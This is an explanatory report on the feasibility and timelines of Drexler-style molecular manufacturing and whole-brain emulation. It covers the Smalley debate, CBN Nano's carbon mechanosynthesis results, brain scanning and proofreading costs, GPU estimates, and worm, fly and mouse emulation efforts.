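Designing and testing the weapons, which the factories would not do, could take longer than making them. Drexler also told Beckstead that the technology was unlikely to surprise anyone watching the field, because stiffer structures and machines with more moving parts would appear first. He thought a secret project was implausible in the conditions of 2014. An open race might still be dangerous, since everyone could see a rival getting close.

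Umbrello and Baum list violence by rogue groups as a harm of molecular manufacturing and possible nuclear disarmament as a benefit. They tentatively conclude that it would do more good than harm, mainly because of its environmental benefits, but they do not quantify the harms or benefits. A war that killed most people would outweigh cleaner industry, so their conclusion depends heavily on how likely such a war is.

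### Runaway replicators

Grey goo is the nickname for tiny robots that copy themselves from whatever they find and eventually consume the living world. Drexler discussed the danger in *Engines of Creation*, and Bill Joy, a cofounder of Sun Microsystems, brought similar fears to a wide audience in *Wired* magazine in 2000.

Molecular manufacturing doesn't need a robot like that, which would have to find fuel and raw materials outdoors, break them down, and carry the tools and instructions for making all its own parts. In Drexler's factory, each device does one job and can't copy itself. The devices are fixed in place and depend on the factory for materials, power and instructions. Together, they could still build another factory.

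Drexler and Phoenix made this argument in "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" (2004). In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) summarises the paper's message that systems without self-replicating machines are simpler and more efficient. A manufacturer would therefore have no commercial reason to develop free-living replicators, and would be very unlikely to make one by accident.

The 2004 argument does little to address deliberate misuse, which Bostrom had ranked as the top risk. Somebody might still build a swarm of self-replicating machines on purpose. Open Philanthropy is very unsure whether that is possible, and Freitas has argued that a swarm would produce enough heat for people to detect and stop it.

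Avoiding free-living replicators also does nothing to prevent an arms race, since a factory without them could make weapons just as quickly. Drexler complained that the panic over grey goo had drawn attention away from strategic competition.

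## Whether and when molecular manufacturing can be built

Nobody knows whether Drexler's factory is possible. Critics doubt that a machine can make the right chemical bond by pushing molecules together, or that tiny gears and motors would work as designed. For decades both sides argued mostly from theory, but between December 2025 and June 2026 a company in Ottawa reported experiments that test part of the chemistry.

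### Smalley's fingers

Drexler's best-known critic was Richard Smalley of Rice University, who won the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering cage-shaped carbon molecules. In *Scientific American* in 2001, he wrote that putting every atom in its place "would require magic fingers" (quoted in the Foresight Institute's rebuttal). He argued that a machine that steered every atom in a reaction would need many fingers in a very small space. Because the fingers would also be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit. They would also be too sticky, because an atom that bonded to a finger might not come off.

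*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) printed four letters between the two men. Drexler replied that his machines neither had nor needed the fingers Smalley described, because the atoms in a reactive molecule are already bonded to each other.

Smalley then changed his objection, arguing that a tool without fingers would have to resemble an enzyme, a protein that surrounds other molecules and guides them through a reaction. Enzymes need water, and living things have never used them to make a silicon crystal or steel. Drexler answered that the factory would contain no enzymes. Chemists already grow diamond and semiconductors from vapour, and he thought atoms fixed around the reacting molecule could serve some of the functions of a liquid.

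Smalley made his best argument in his last letter. He agreed that a robot arm could force two molecules to react, but "most of the time it won't be the reaction you want". Drexler had said that an engineer who got the wrong product could change the molecules, their position or their surroundings, or aim for a different product. Smalley expected very few reactions to work reliably, though only experiments could show how few.

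### The 2006 review

Congress asked the National Research Council to study whether molecular self-assembly was feasible for manufacturing. In self-assembly, molecules fit together by themselves, which is not what Drexler proposed. The council's committee still gave four pages of its report to his ideas. According to Open Philanthropy, it identified no specific error in his calculations.

The National Academy of Sciences' *A Matter of Size* (2006) concludes that nobody could yet reliably predict the speed, error rates or energy efficiency that molecular manufacturing systems would eventually reach. It recommends funding researchers who can produce experimental demonstrations and link them to the theory. Drexler, in *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, calls the committee's recommendations favourable. That is fair to its advice on funding, but the committee took no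 position on whether a molecular factory would work. It also mentioned evidence that biological systems can operate in conditions far outside those of a living cell, which weakens Smalley's argument about water.

Britain's Royal Society was more dismissive, reporting no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible and no interest from mainstream scientists or industry. Open Philanthropy points out that the Royal Society gave the subject only two pages and seemed to have in mind the free-moving assemblers of *Engines of Creation* rather than factories.

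### Making bonds by hand

Researchers at IBM began arranging single atoms on a surface with a scanning probe microscope in 1989. Most early work dragged atoms sideways or shifted them with electric current. In 2003 Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues moved selected silicon atoms vertically by pressing the microscope's tip gently against the surface, and in 2008 Yoshiaki Sugimoto and colleagues drew patterns by swapping atoms between tip and surface. Both experiments used mechanical force to place atoms, but neither built up larger structures from them.

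The Ottawa company, CBN Nano Technologies, belongs to the Canadian Bank Note Company and receives funding from the Canadian government. Its researchers include Freitas and Merkle. The company's microscope reverses the usual arrangement of a sharp needle above a flat surface. Tall molecules stand on silicon, and a silicon chip with a flat end hangs above them. Each molecule acts as a needle for viewing the chip and as a tool for changing it. Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, used such a molecule to pull single hydrogen atoms off the chip.

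Adding atoms is harder. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, describe how they placed pairs of carbon atoms:

1. They used electrical pulses to remove two hydrogen atoms from the chip, which left two silicon atoms ready to bond.
2. They knocked a protective iodine atom off a tool molecule, exposing a reactive pair of carbon atoms.
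3. They switched off the voltage and brought the chip toward the tool, going 0.05 nanometres deeper on each attempt, until the carbon bonded to the silicon.
4. They pulled the chip away. The carbon pair broke off the tool and tipped over to form a bridge between the two silicon atoms.

They repeated this to draw an X from nine pairs, or 18 carbon atoms. They also attached new pairs to existing ones, making chains of four carbon atoms. In a companion paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) tried the same tool on bare silicon, and then a redesigned tool meant to remove silicon atoms.

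| Operation | Temperature | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Place a carbon pair on prepared silicon | 4 K | 184 of 197 (93%) |
| Place a second pair beside it | 4 K | 71 of 73 (97%) |
| Lengthen one pair into a four-carbon chain | 4 K | 45 of 49 (92%) |
| Lengthen the other pair | 4 K | 27 of 32 (84%) |
| Place a carbon pair on bare silicon | 4 K | 107 of 197 (54%) |
| Remove a silicon atom with the redesigned tool | 4 K | 63 of 63 |
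| Remove a silicon atom with the redesigned tool | 77 K | 100 of 100 |

(A temperature of 4 K is about −269°C, and 77 K is about −196°C.)

These results refute Smalley's claim that precise reactions need something like an enzyme in a liquid, because the tool is a small dry molecule working in a vacuum. They also support Drexler's point about changing the conditions. Preparing the surface raised the success rate from 54 to 93 percent. The researchers also redesigned the tool by replacing one germanium atom with carbon and shortening the legs, and the new version never left carbon behind on the chip.

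But Smalley's list is still short. It now includes removing hydrogen, removing silicon, placing carbon pairs and lengthening a chain. He was also right that the chemistry is subtle. In step 4, the carbon pair could break away from either the tool or the chip. Cowie and colleagues calculated that its bond to the tool is about 1 percent stronger, but in practice that bond is nearly always the one that breaks.

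These success rates are also far too low for a factory. All four carbon steps in the table would succeed together about 70 percent of the time. At 93 percent per step, a sequence of 100 steps would finish without a mistake about once in 1,400 tries. That 7 percent error rate is about 70 billion times the one in a trillion Drexler hopes for. The redesigned tool succeeded 163 times without a failure, but even that result is compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 2 percent.

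### Surfaces, heat and friction

The physicist Richard Jones questions whether tiny machine parts would keep their designed shape. A designer can draw a gear with its atoms in neat rows, but atoms at a surface have unused bonds and may shift to complete them. The smaller the part, the larger the share of its atoms that lie at the surface. Blue and colleagues saw this kind of shift on silicon when they removed two atoms from neighbouring rows and the atoms left behind paired up in a new position. The new arrangement was stable and repeatable, so a designer might plan for it, but a drawing that ignored it would be wrong.

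Jones's second concern is heat. Drexler's arm would stray by only about 0.02 nanometres at room temperature, according to the spring formula, but a factory also has long trains of gears and bearings that all flex. The Ottawa experiments avoid most of this problem because they are so cold. The same arm would move about a ninth as far at 4 K as at room temperature, and about half as far at 77 K.

Friction matters because small machines have a lot of surface for their size. Drexler proposes shaping sliding parts so that the bumps formed by their atoms do not line up and lock together. The Ottawa experiments do not test this, since nobody has yet used the method to build a moving part. There is less new evidence on friction than on Jones's other two objections.

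### The route through probe tips

Researchers call the path that starts from scanning probes the hard route, because it works with stiff materials from the beginning. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at Nottingham who has worked on it, told Open Philanthropy that he favoured this route but doubted that it could make large objects from just any material. To get from the Ottawa experiments to a factory, engineers would still need:

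- reactions that build a solid block of a stiff material such as diamond, instead of a pattern on silicon
- a way to reload tools, since each molecule now delivers one carbon pair and the operator then moves to a fresh one
- reliable operation at higher temperatures, or a cheap way to keep a whole factory cold
- automatic detection and repair of mistakes, which Blue and colleagues have begun by plucking off stray silicon atoms
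- a finished part that comes loose from the surface and moves
- tiny arms that can replace the microscope, and then make more arms

The last item may be the hardest, given how many arms a factory needs.

### From 37 molecules to a gram

Microscopes also need skilled operators. Narasimha, Telychko and colleagues trained AI to do much of this work at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee (*Automated Construction of Artificial Lattice Structures with Designer Electronic States*, 2025). One program finds carbon monoxide molecules on a copper surface. Another chooses the voltage, current and speed at which the microscope's needle drags a molecule. The second program learns which settings work over many attempts, earning 100 points when the molecule lands close enough to its target and at most 10 for moving it part of the way.

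The system arranged 37 molecules into a lattice that makes electrons in the copper behave as they do in graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026), a release from the US Department of Energy, reports that this took about 900 attempts over 25 hours, or around 24 attempts per molecule. The release first says that the AI worked without a human operator, but later adds that a person sometimes had to repair the needle. Narasimha and colleagues call their system semi-automated.

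The release came out in September 2026, but the experiment is at least a year older. The needle slid whole molecules along the surface without joining them together, so this was not mechanosynthesis. 37 is not a large number for this kind of work, since Narasimha and colleagues cite another group's kilobyte of atomic memory from 2016. The experiment is new in how much of the job the AI learned to do.

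A gram of carbon monoxide contains about 2.15 × 10²² molecules. At 37 molecules every 25 hours, one microscope would need about 1.7 billion billion years to place them all, or 120 million times the age of the universe. One of Drexler's proposed arms would work about 2.4 billion times as fast. Better AI could reduce failed attempts, but even with none, the microscope would have been only 24 times faster.

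Other methods can change more atoms at once. Chemistry World's *Atomic manipulation enters the mesoscale as 40,000 atoms repositioned in single crystal* reports that researchers used an electron beam in 2026 to create 40,000 chosen defects in a crystal. The beam alters an existing crystal, so the method may lead to useful materials without bringing a general-purpose factory much closer.

### The route through proteins and DNA

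Drexler and Jones both prefer the soft route, which starts with molecules that fold and fit together by themselves in water. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler* (2015) describes a plan in which engineers would first design proteins or DNA that assemble into something like a microscopic 3D printer. Light would drive its motors in steps of about a nanometre. The printing head would uncover a chosen spot on a surface, and a building block drifting in the water would attach there, so the head would never have to pick anything up.

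This printer would be too floppy to place small molecules. If heat typically moved its head by one nanometre, the spring formula would give a stiffness of about 0.004 newtons per metre. Drexler's precise arm needs to be about 2,400 times stiffer. The printer would therefore have to make a stiffer machine, which would then make an even stiffer one. Later machines would hold molecules in position but let random motion turn them the right way round. Water would carry the parts through all these stages, and engineers would remove it only afterwards.

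The soft route also has large gaps. Engineers still need to:

- build a protein or DNA machine that places blocks at chosen sites on command
- find building blocks that it can join into something stiffer than itself
- repeat this over several generations of machines
- replace the water with conveyors and other machinery that deliver and turn each molecule

Jones told Open Philanthropy that it was completely unclear how anyone would get from soft machines to hard ones, though he could not rule out such a transition on specific technical grounds.

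AI has helped most with the start of this route. A protein is a chain that folds into a shape, and for decades designers struggled to predict which chain would produce the shape they wanted. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, and newer programs that design proteins to meet given requirements have largely solved that problem. Drexler says they have unblocked a path he first proposed in 1981. He still expects a long series of further steps, with several more generations of materials and devices, and thinks AI will determine how quickly they happen because design will again be the bottleneck.

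Jones's doubt still applies, because a better protein is still soft and still works in water. In 2015 Drexler said that soft machines were hard to design but fairly easy to make, while hard machines were simple to design but had so far been impossible to make. If that is right, AI has removed the main obstacle to soft machines, which was design, but has done much less about the main obstacle to hard ones, which is making them.

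### Published timelines

Forecasts for molecular manufacturing differ by centuries. In 2013 Robin Hanson guessed that something like it was 100 to 300 years away. In January 2015 Drexler did not expect nanofactories within ten years, but thought a well-organised, focused project might build them in that time. The ten years have passed without a nanofactory or such a project, so his claim about what a project could achieve remains untested.

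The most detailed forecast is in Snodin's *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area* (2022). Snodin has a relevant PhD and describes his numbers as very rough and unstable. He gave a 20 to 70 percent chance that advanced nanotechnology is possible at all. His definition is broader than Drexler's design and includes any system that uses nanoscale machinery to assemble small molecules into a wide range of cheap products very quickly. He gave a 5 to 25 percent chance that a factory close to Drexler's is possible, one that could make its own weight in products within three days for at most $1,000 a kilogram.

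Snodin's median date for advanced nanotechnology, if it is possible, was 2110. He guessed that the field had made perhaps a tenth of the necessary progress in 35 years. At that pace the rest would take more than 300 years, so his median depends on progress speeding up a great deal.

He gave a 4 to 5 percent chance of advanced nanotechnology by 2040. Of this, 1 to 2 points were for its arriving before transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The other 3 points come from multiplying three guesses:

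- a 16 percent chance of transformative AI by 2040
- a 50 percent chance that advanced nanotechnology is possible
- a 40 percent chance that, given both, the AI leads to the technology by 2040

The 16 percent looks far too low after the AI progress since 2022. Raising it to 50 percent and leaving the other two guesses alone would give 10 percent instead of 3. The chance of nanotechnology arriving first should also fall, since faster AI progress leaves less time for that to happen.

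The Ottawa results are evidence in the other direction. Snodin thought that scanning probes were not the most promising approach, but that surprisingly quick progress with them was perhaps the most likely way for the technology to prove easier than it seemed. Placing carbon pairs with 93 percent success is progress with scanning probes, but it was not quick. According to *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, a scientist now at CBN joined its predecessor, Nanofactory Corporation, in 2008. The company therefore took at least 17 years to publish its first reactions, and it has not yet reported building a solid block or a moving part.

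## Whole-brain emulation: what it requires and how far it has come

Researchers have run computer models that include nearly every neuron in a fly's brain, while nobody has yet made a moving part by mechanosynthesis. That makes whole-brain emulation easier to test than molecular manufacturing. The fly models still leave out a great deal, including almost everything that would let the fly learn.

### Emulation, simulation and imitation

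In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom published a roadmap for whole-brain emulation that separated emulating a brain from simulating it. A simulation gives the same outputs as the brain, while an emulation also reproduces the internal steps that lead to those outputs, down to a chosen level of detail. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues) keeps this distinction in its review of progress since the roadmap.

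A chatbot trained on somebody's diary could copy the writer's style and opinions. But if a friend asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the chatbot would probably make something up, while an emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. No amount of training on the diary would fix this, because a diary holds far too little information to reconstruct the brain that produced it.

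Brain-inspired AI isn't emulation either. An artificial neural network is based on the idea of simple units joined by connections of different strengths, but engineers set those strengths by training the network on data, not by copying anyone's brain. The trained network may still do the same work as a person.

In a web summary of the review, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, give minimum criteria for calling a model a brain emulation:

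- It covers approximately all the neurons.
- Its connections follow an accurate connectome, or map of the real synapses.
- It includes different types of neuron.
- Each neuron is at least a "point neuron", a single unit that adds up its inputs and fires.
- It runs on the timescale of spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons send.

The review counts a model as covering the whole brain if it has 90 percent of the neurons, while the web summary requires 95 percent. A model that meets the criteria is only a candidate and may still be inaccurate.

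The list omits learning. Schons led the work on the review, but his *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) sets a stricter standard. He thinks any viable emulation must include changes in the wiring caused by activity, as well as hormones and some cells other than neurons. His standard fits the usual purpose of emulation better, since a copy of a person that could never form a new memory would soon stop behaving like that person.

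### Scanning

The gap between two neurons at a synapse is 20 to 30 nanometres wide, and the thinnest axons, the fibres that carry signals away from a neuron, are about 50 nanometres across. To trace the axons and find the synapses, researchers usually want images with voxels (three-dimensional pixels) of 10 to 20 nanometres. Nobody can scan a whole living brain that finely, so researchers have to fix a dead brain with chemicals, cut it up and photograph the pieces.

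Electron microscopes easily reach this resolution. The fastest scan with 91 beams at once and record up to about 200 million voxels a second in continuous use. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate the time for a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres:

1. With 10-nanometre voxels, the brain contains 5 × 10¹⁷ voxels.
2. At 2 × 10⁸ voxels a second, one microscope needs 2.5 × 10⁹ seconds, or about 80 years.
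3. Twenty microscopes would therefore need four years.

A human brain is about 2,400 times larger, so imaging it would take around 190,000 microscope-years. Finishing in four years would require 48,000 microscopes. At $0.5 million to $10 million each, the microscopes alone would cost $24 billion to $480 billion. Using 15-nanometre voxels would reduce the number to record by a factor of about 3.4, but the job would still be enormous.

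In expansion microscopy, technicians soak thin pieces of brain tissue in a gel that swells in water and stretches the tissue with it. After a 16-fold expansion, an ordinary light microscope can see details that were originally about 20 nanometres across. A team using an expansion method called LICONN imaged 0.001 cubic millimetres of mouse brain in 6.5 hours. At that speed, one microscope would cover 1.35 cubic millimetres a year.

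LICONN used a standard laboratory microscope. Another system, ExA-SPIM, records voxels 56 times as fast and costs $175,000 to $250,000, but its images are too coarse to trace every neuron. If engineers could combine LICONN's sample preparation with optics as fast as ExA-SPIM's, imaging a brain in enough detail to trace every neuron would take much less time.

| Method | Mouse brain | Human brain |
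|---|---|---|
| Electron microscope with 91 beams | 80 microscope-years | 190,000 microscope-years |
| Expansion, at LICONN's speed | 370 microscope-years | 890,000 microscope-years |
| Expansion with 56 times faster optics (not yet built) | 7 microscope-years | 16,000 microscope-years |

Sixteen thousand microscopes could scan a human brain in a year. At ExA-SPIM's price, they would cost about $3 billion to $4 billion, not counting staff, chemicals and storage.

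Expansion also shows more of the brain's chemistry. Electron microscopes show the shape of a synapse but very little about which receptor molecules it contains, and these affect how strongly it responds. Technicians can stain expanded tissue for particular proteins, and one group has shown more than 20 in the same sample. Each extra round of staining means imaging the tissue again. Nobody knows how many proteins an emulation needs, so anyone planning a scan would have to guess the number of rounds, and a wrong guess would be serious because the scan destroys the brain.

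### Tracing the neurons

After the scan, software has to trace each neuron from one image to the next. An axon one millimetre long crosses 50,000 slices, each 20 nanometres thick. Even at one error per 10,000 slices, the software would make five errors, and each could connect the axon to the wrong neuron.

People have had to find and correct these mistakes, which can take 40 hours for a single mouse neuron. According to Schons, the Wellcome Trust estimated in 2023 that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million and that human proofreading would add $7 billion to $21 billion.

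AI has changed this estimate more than it has changed any other part of the budget. In 2025 Google researchers introduced PATHFINDER, which learns what real neurons look like and rejects connections that would produce an implausible neuron. In their tests, it let proofreaders get through 84 times as much tissue. The nonprofit E11 Bio is trying to make tracing easier by giving each neuron its own combination of proteins that works like a barcode. Software can then match two pieces of a neuron even if the tissue between them is damaged.

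Schons now thinks a team could map a whole mouse brain in about five years for $100 million, though elsewhere in the same essay he estimates that a first map would cost in the low hundreds of millions. Both estimates depend on software doing nearly all the proofreading. Reconstructing a neuron cost about $16,500 in the first worm map and about $100 in recent work on small animals. To map a whole brain for $1 billion, that cost would have to fall to about $10 per neuron for a mouse and one cent per neuron for a human.

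### Modelling the signals

A connectome shows which neurons connect but not how they behave. For that, a programmer needs equations. One of the simplest treats a neuron as a leaky store of electric charge:

τ du/dt = −(u − u_rest) + RI

- u is the voltage across the neuron's outer membrane.
- u_rest is the voltage when the neuron is at rest.
- τ (tau) is a time that measures how slowly extra voltage leaks away.
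- R is the electrical resistance of the membrane.
- I is the current arriving from other neurons.

When u reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and u drops back. Suppose τ is 20 milliseconds, the threshold is 15 millivolts above rest, and each incoming spike raises the voltage by 10 millivolts. One spike isn't enough to make the neuron fire, and a second is enough only if it arrives within about 14 milliseconds, before half of the voltage added by the first has leaked away.

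More detailed equations, which Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley worked out from squid nerves in 1952, track the flow of sodium and potassium through the membrane. Modellers can also divide a neuron into several compartments, so that a signal on one branch affects another only after a delay. Researchers therefore understand signalling over milliseconds fairly well, but they don't know how much of this detail an emulation needs.

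Researchers also have to find the right numbers for the equations. Different sets of numbers can produce the same output, so a model may match recordings for the wrong reasons. The best remedy is to record more neurons, preferably while switching some on and off to see how the others respond. But nobody has recorded more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal at once. The best results cover about half of a worm's neurons and 80 percent of a larval zebrafish's brain.

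Recording neural activity is much harder in mammals. One group measured a million mouse neurons twice a second, or 2 million measurements a second. Schons calculates that following all 70 million neurons in a mouse brain at the speed of their spikes would take 14 billion measurements a second. Better cameras alone won't be enough, because brain tissue scatters light and microscopes can pick out single cells only in the top 1 to 1.5 millimetres.

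Emulating a mammal would therefore mean predicting how each neuron behaves from its shape and chemistry. Some evidence suggests that this can work. In one part of the mouse cortex, researchers found that the size of a synapse reliably predicts its strength. An emulation would need many other properties too, and Schons calls the general approach speculative.

### Modelling how synapses change

Synapses also change with use. For changes that last from milliseconds to seconds, two standard models fit the measurements well. Changes over hours and days, which probably underlie learning and memory, are much harder to model.

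Under a common rule, a synapse strengthens when the sending neuron fires tens of milliseconds before the receiving one, and weakens when the order is reversed. Simple versions of the rule are inaccurate when neurons fire in bursts or at different rates. In a real brain, long-term changes also involve long chains of chemical reactions, and neurons grow new connections and lose old ones.

To learn the actual rules by which synapses change, researchers would like to watch the same synapses for days. But the microscopes that show synapses in enough detail work on dead tissue, so they capture each synapse only once. Experiments on slices of living tissue allow repeated measurements, but a slice doesn't receive the signals it would get inside an animal.

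An emulation with fixed synapses might answer a question and then forget the conversation. One with slightly wrong rules for changing its synapses might start out as the right person and gradually become somebody else. Small chemical changes can greatly affect memory. People who take benzodiazepine sedatives, for example, can often hold a conversation and later remember none of it.

The hardest requirement may be a description of how human synapses change over a week. A rich enough funder could buy thousands of microscopes and chips, but that description isn't yet available at any price.

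### Computing

The 2008 roadmap estimated that emulating a human brain could take from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations a second, depending on how much detail matters. Models made of simplified neurons and synapses are near the low end. Zanichelli and colleagues' web summary gives about 10¹⁹ operations a second and 1 to 3 petabytes (1 to 3 million gigabytes) of memory for a human brain. That processing speed is a million times Moravec's estimate of 10¹³, but Moravec was estimating what it would take to do the brain's work without copying how the brain does it.

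Schons estimates that a human brain would need about 20,000 graphics processors, or GPUs, the chips that also run most AI. A rough calculation for Nvidia's H100, which has 80 gigabytes of memory, gives a similar number:

1. The human neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, has about 164 trillion synapses. The total for the whole brain is less certain.
2. Suppose the program stores three numbers about the state of each synapse, using two bytes for each, and four bytes for the address of the neuron it connects to. That makes 10 bytes.
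3. The synapses then need 1.64 petabytes.
4. Dividing by 80 gigabytes gives about 20,500 chips.

The neurons add little because there are about 2,000 of these synapses per neuron. If the three numbers needed four bytes each, the total would rise to about 33,000 chips. Using chips with 288 gigabytes of memory, such as Nvidia's newer Blackwell Ultra, would reduce the original figure to about 5,700.

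Memory determines the number of chips needed only if the program avoids unnecessary computation. Most programs update every synapse 10,000 times a second, while a typical neuron in the human cortex fires between 0.5 and 4 times a second. Carrying out 10¹⁹ operations a second would take around 150,000 H100 chips, since the general-purpose circuits on each manage about 67 trillion a second. Updating a synapse only when a spike arrives cuts the work by several orders of magnitude, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, but few of the tools researchers use on GPUs support this yet.

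The chips would also have to exchange spikes fast enough. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 GPUs. Simulating five minutes of brain activity took ten hours, mainly because the chips had to wait for messages from each other. The simulation tested the computers but did not emulate any particular person's brain. The researchers guessed the wiring from a brain scan far too coarse to show single cells, and gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number.

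All these estimates leave out long-term learning. If learning doubled the information stored at each synapse, the number of chips needed would roughly double. Even so, computing is probably the smallest obstacle. The El Capitan supercomputer in California has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory, more than three times what the simple calculation requires, but researchers lack the data to fill it.

### The worm

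*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a worm about a millimetre long with roughly 300 neurons. John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published a map of its wiring in 1986 after 15 years of work. Their computer's 64 kilobytes of memory were too little for the job, so they traced the neurons through printed images with coloured pens. Nobody has faithfully emulated the worm in the forty years since.

The most complete attempt is BAAIWorm, from 2024. It connects 136 detailed model neurons to a simulated body with 96 muscles, and the body's movements change what the worm senses next. The model crawls in a realistic zigzag towards a chemical that attracts it. But it includes fewer than half of the worm's neurons and reproduces only this one behaviour. Its developers also adjusted the synapses until the neurons' activity resembled recordings from real worms, so the movement didn't come from the wiring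 map alone.

Critics of emulation often cite the worm as evidence that a wiring map isn't enough, and they are right on this point. Researchers stimulated neurons in the worm's head one at a time and measured the effects across 23,433 pairs of neurons. Signals often didn't follow the routes the map predicted, because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they don't touch. The worm makes more than 300 signalling chemicals called neuropeptides, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no simulation of the worm that included them.

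The history of attempts to emulate the worm is weaker evidence that emulation would fail with better data, because nobody has had that data. Schons explains that a crawling worm swings its head by nearly twice its own width every second and twists into shapes that tracking software can't follow. The best recordings of freely moving worms cover less than a third of their neurons.

One group trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, and the networks could predict up to about 20 seconds of activity. Judging by how the errors shrank as the group added data, predicting two minutes would take recordings from around 8,400 worms, which would be a large but not impossible project.

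### Flies and fish

The adult fruit fly brain has about 140,000 neurons. Its complete wiring map, FlyWire, appeared in 2024 after 33 person-years of proofreading. Philip Shiu and colleagues then turned it into a model of more than 127,000 neurons and 50 million synapses.

The model uses leaky neurons like the one in the equation above. Apart from the wiring and standard values from earlier studies, it has only one number, which the researchers tuned to set how strongly every synapse acts. They chose a value that made sugar-sensing neurons strongly activate a neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts. They then compared the model's predictions with experiments on real flies, mostly involving feeding and grooming, and 91 percent of the 164 predictions were correct.

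That is good evidence that wiring can explain a lot of behaviour, at least in these circuits, which biologists already knew well. But the model can't learn, and its neurons are silent until stimulated, whereas a living brain is always active. The model has about 91 percent of the brain's neurons, which meets the review's threshold for a whole brain but not the web summary's.

In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems announced that it had connected this kind of model to a simulated body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* describes an emulated brain of over 125,000 neurons connected to a virtual fly in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Human Progress's *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload* repeats the claim that the fly's several behaviours were "driven by the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics". It also gives the earlier brain model's accuracy as 95 percent,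 not 91.

Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), was more cautious, calling the fly "still very much a work-in-progress" and a first step. On an effective altruism forum, Braathen had wondered whether the virtual fly might feel pleasure and pain, but after reading this account doubted that the fly was a full brain emulation.

A more specific reason for doubt is that FlyWire covers only the brain, while a fly's legs are controlled largely by its nerve cord, which does some of the work of a human spinal cord. Some other program therefore had to turn the brain model's output into leg movements. Eon used a virtual body from NeuroMechFly, whose developers had already trained an earlier version to walk without a copied brain. The brain model may have determined when the fly walked or groomed, while other software controlled much of how it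 moved.

Shuffling the brain's connections would help settle the matter, since any behaviour that remained could not have depended on the real wiring. Shiu co-wrote the 2025 review and discloses in it that he owns shares in Eon.

Newer maps could replace some of the borrowed software. *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presented a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord in September. The Janelia research campus in Virginia led the work with Google and other partners and released the data in 2025. The map has about 166,000 neurons, including 33,000 in the nerve cord, so a model built on it could carry a signal from the eyes to the neurons that move the legs.

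Another map, published in *Nature* in June 2026, shows the nervous system's connections with the rest of the fly's body. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals* reports that many local circuits work together to coordinate behaviour. If so, a model of the brain alone would miss part of what produces the fly's behaviour.

Larval zebrafish may provide the best test. They have about 100,000 neurons and are transparent, so researchers can observe activity in most of the brain through a microscope. Researchers from Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded about 70,000 neurons in one fish for two hours and then scanned its brain with an electron microscope. Schons expected the wiring map to be ready in 2026. Modellers could then build a network from the wiring and check it against the same fish's recorded activity, which nobody has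 been able to do for a whole brain.

### The mouse

The mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, 500 times as many as the fly's. The largest piece anyone has mapped in detail is a cubic millimetre of the visual cortex, about 0.2 percent of the brain. This piece contains around 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. By January 2025 people had proofread the axons of only about 1,700 of those neurons.

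Larger maps are under way. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health started a $150 million programme with 11 projects. Two of them aim to map up to 10 cubic millimetres each:

- A Harvard-led team is mapping part of the hippocampus, a region important for memory. Changes in government funding in early 2025 seem to have affected the project, but the technical work has continued.
- The Allen Institute is mapping a circuit that links the cortex to deeper regions, using two 91-beam electron microscopes over five years.

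Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that scanning a whole mouse brain in the same five years would take 40 to 50 such microscopes, or at least 200 microscope-years. They calculate that it would take only 80 if the machines never stopped. The human figure of 190,000 is probably too low because it also assumes that the machines never stop.

Models of the mouse brain are even less complete than the maps. One detailed model covers about 52,000 neurons in a column of the visual cortex, but its makers estimated the connections from statistics. Another group trained a neural network on recordings from mice watching films, and it could predict individual neurons' responses to new films. This is a simulation rather than an emulation, because the network's internal connections are not the mouse's.

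The largest comparable map of human brain tissue also covers about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain. People have fully proofread 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

### When it might arrive

In an older forecast, Sandberg put the median date for human whole-brain emulation at 2064. Newer estimates can use the fly brain maps and take into account much cheaper proofreading. Zanichelli and colleagues think neuroscientists are now collecting enough data to emulate animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as fruit flies and larval zebrafish. Schons gives dates and costs that he describes as optimistic.

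| Brain | Date | Cost | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly or larval zebrafish | In three to eight years (2029–2034) | About $100 million | Not given |
| Mouse | 2030s | About $1 billion | Up to 10 times the cost and 10 more years |
| Human | Late 2040s | Tens of billions of dollars | Up to 10 times the cost and 20 to 50 more years |

With the extra years, the human date could slip to between the late 2060s and the late 2090s, so Schons doesn't really contradict Sandberg. The mouse and human dates also assume that emulations of smaller animals work first. If a fly emulation built from a complete wiring map and good recordings still didn't behave like a fly, researchers would have to find out what was missing before spending billions on a mouse.

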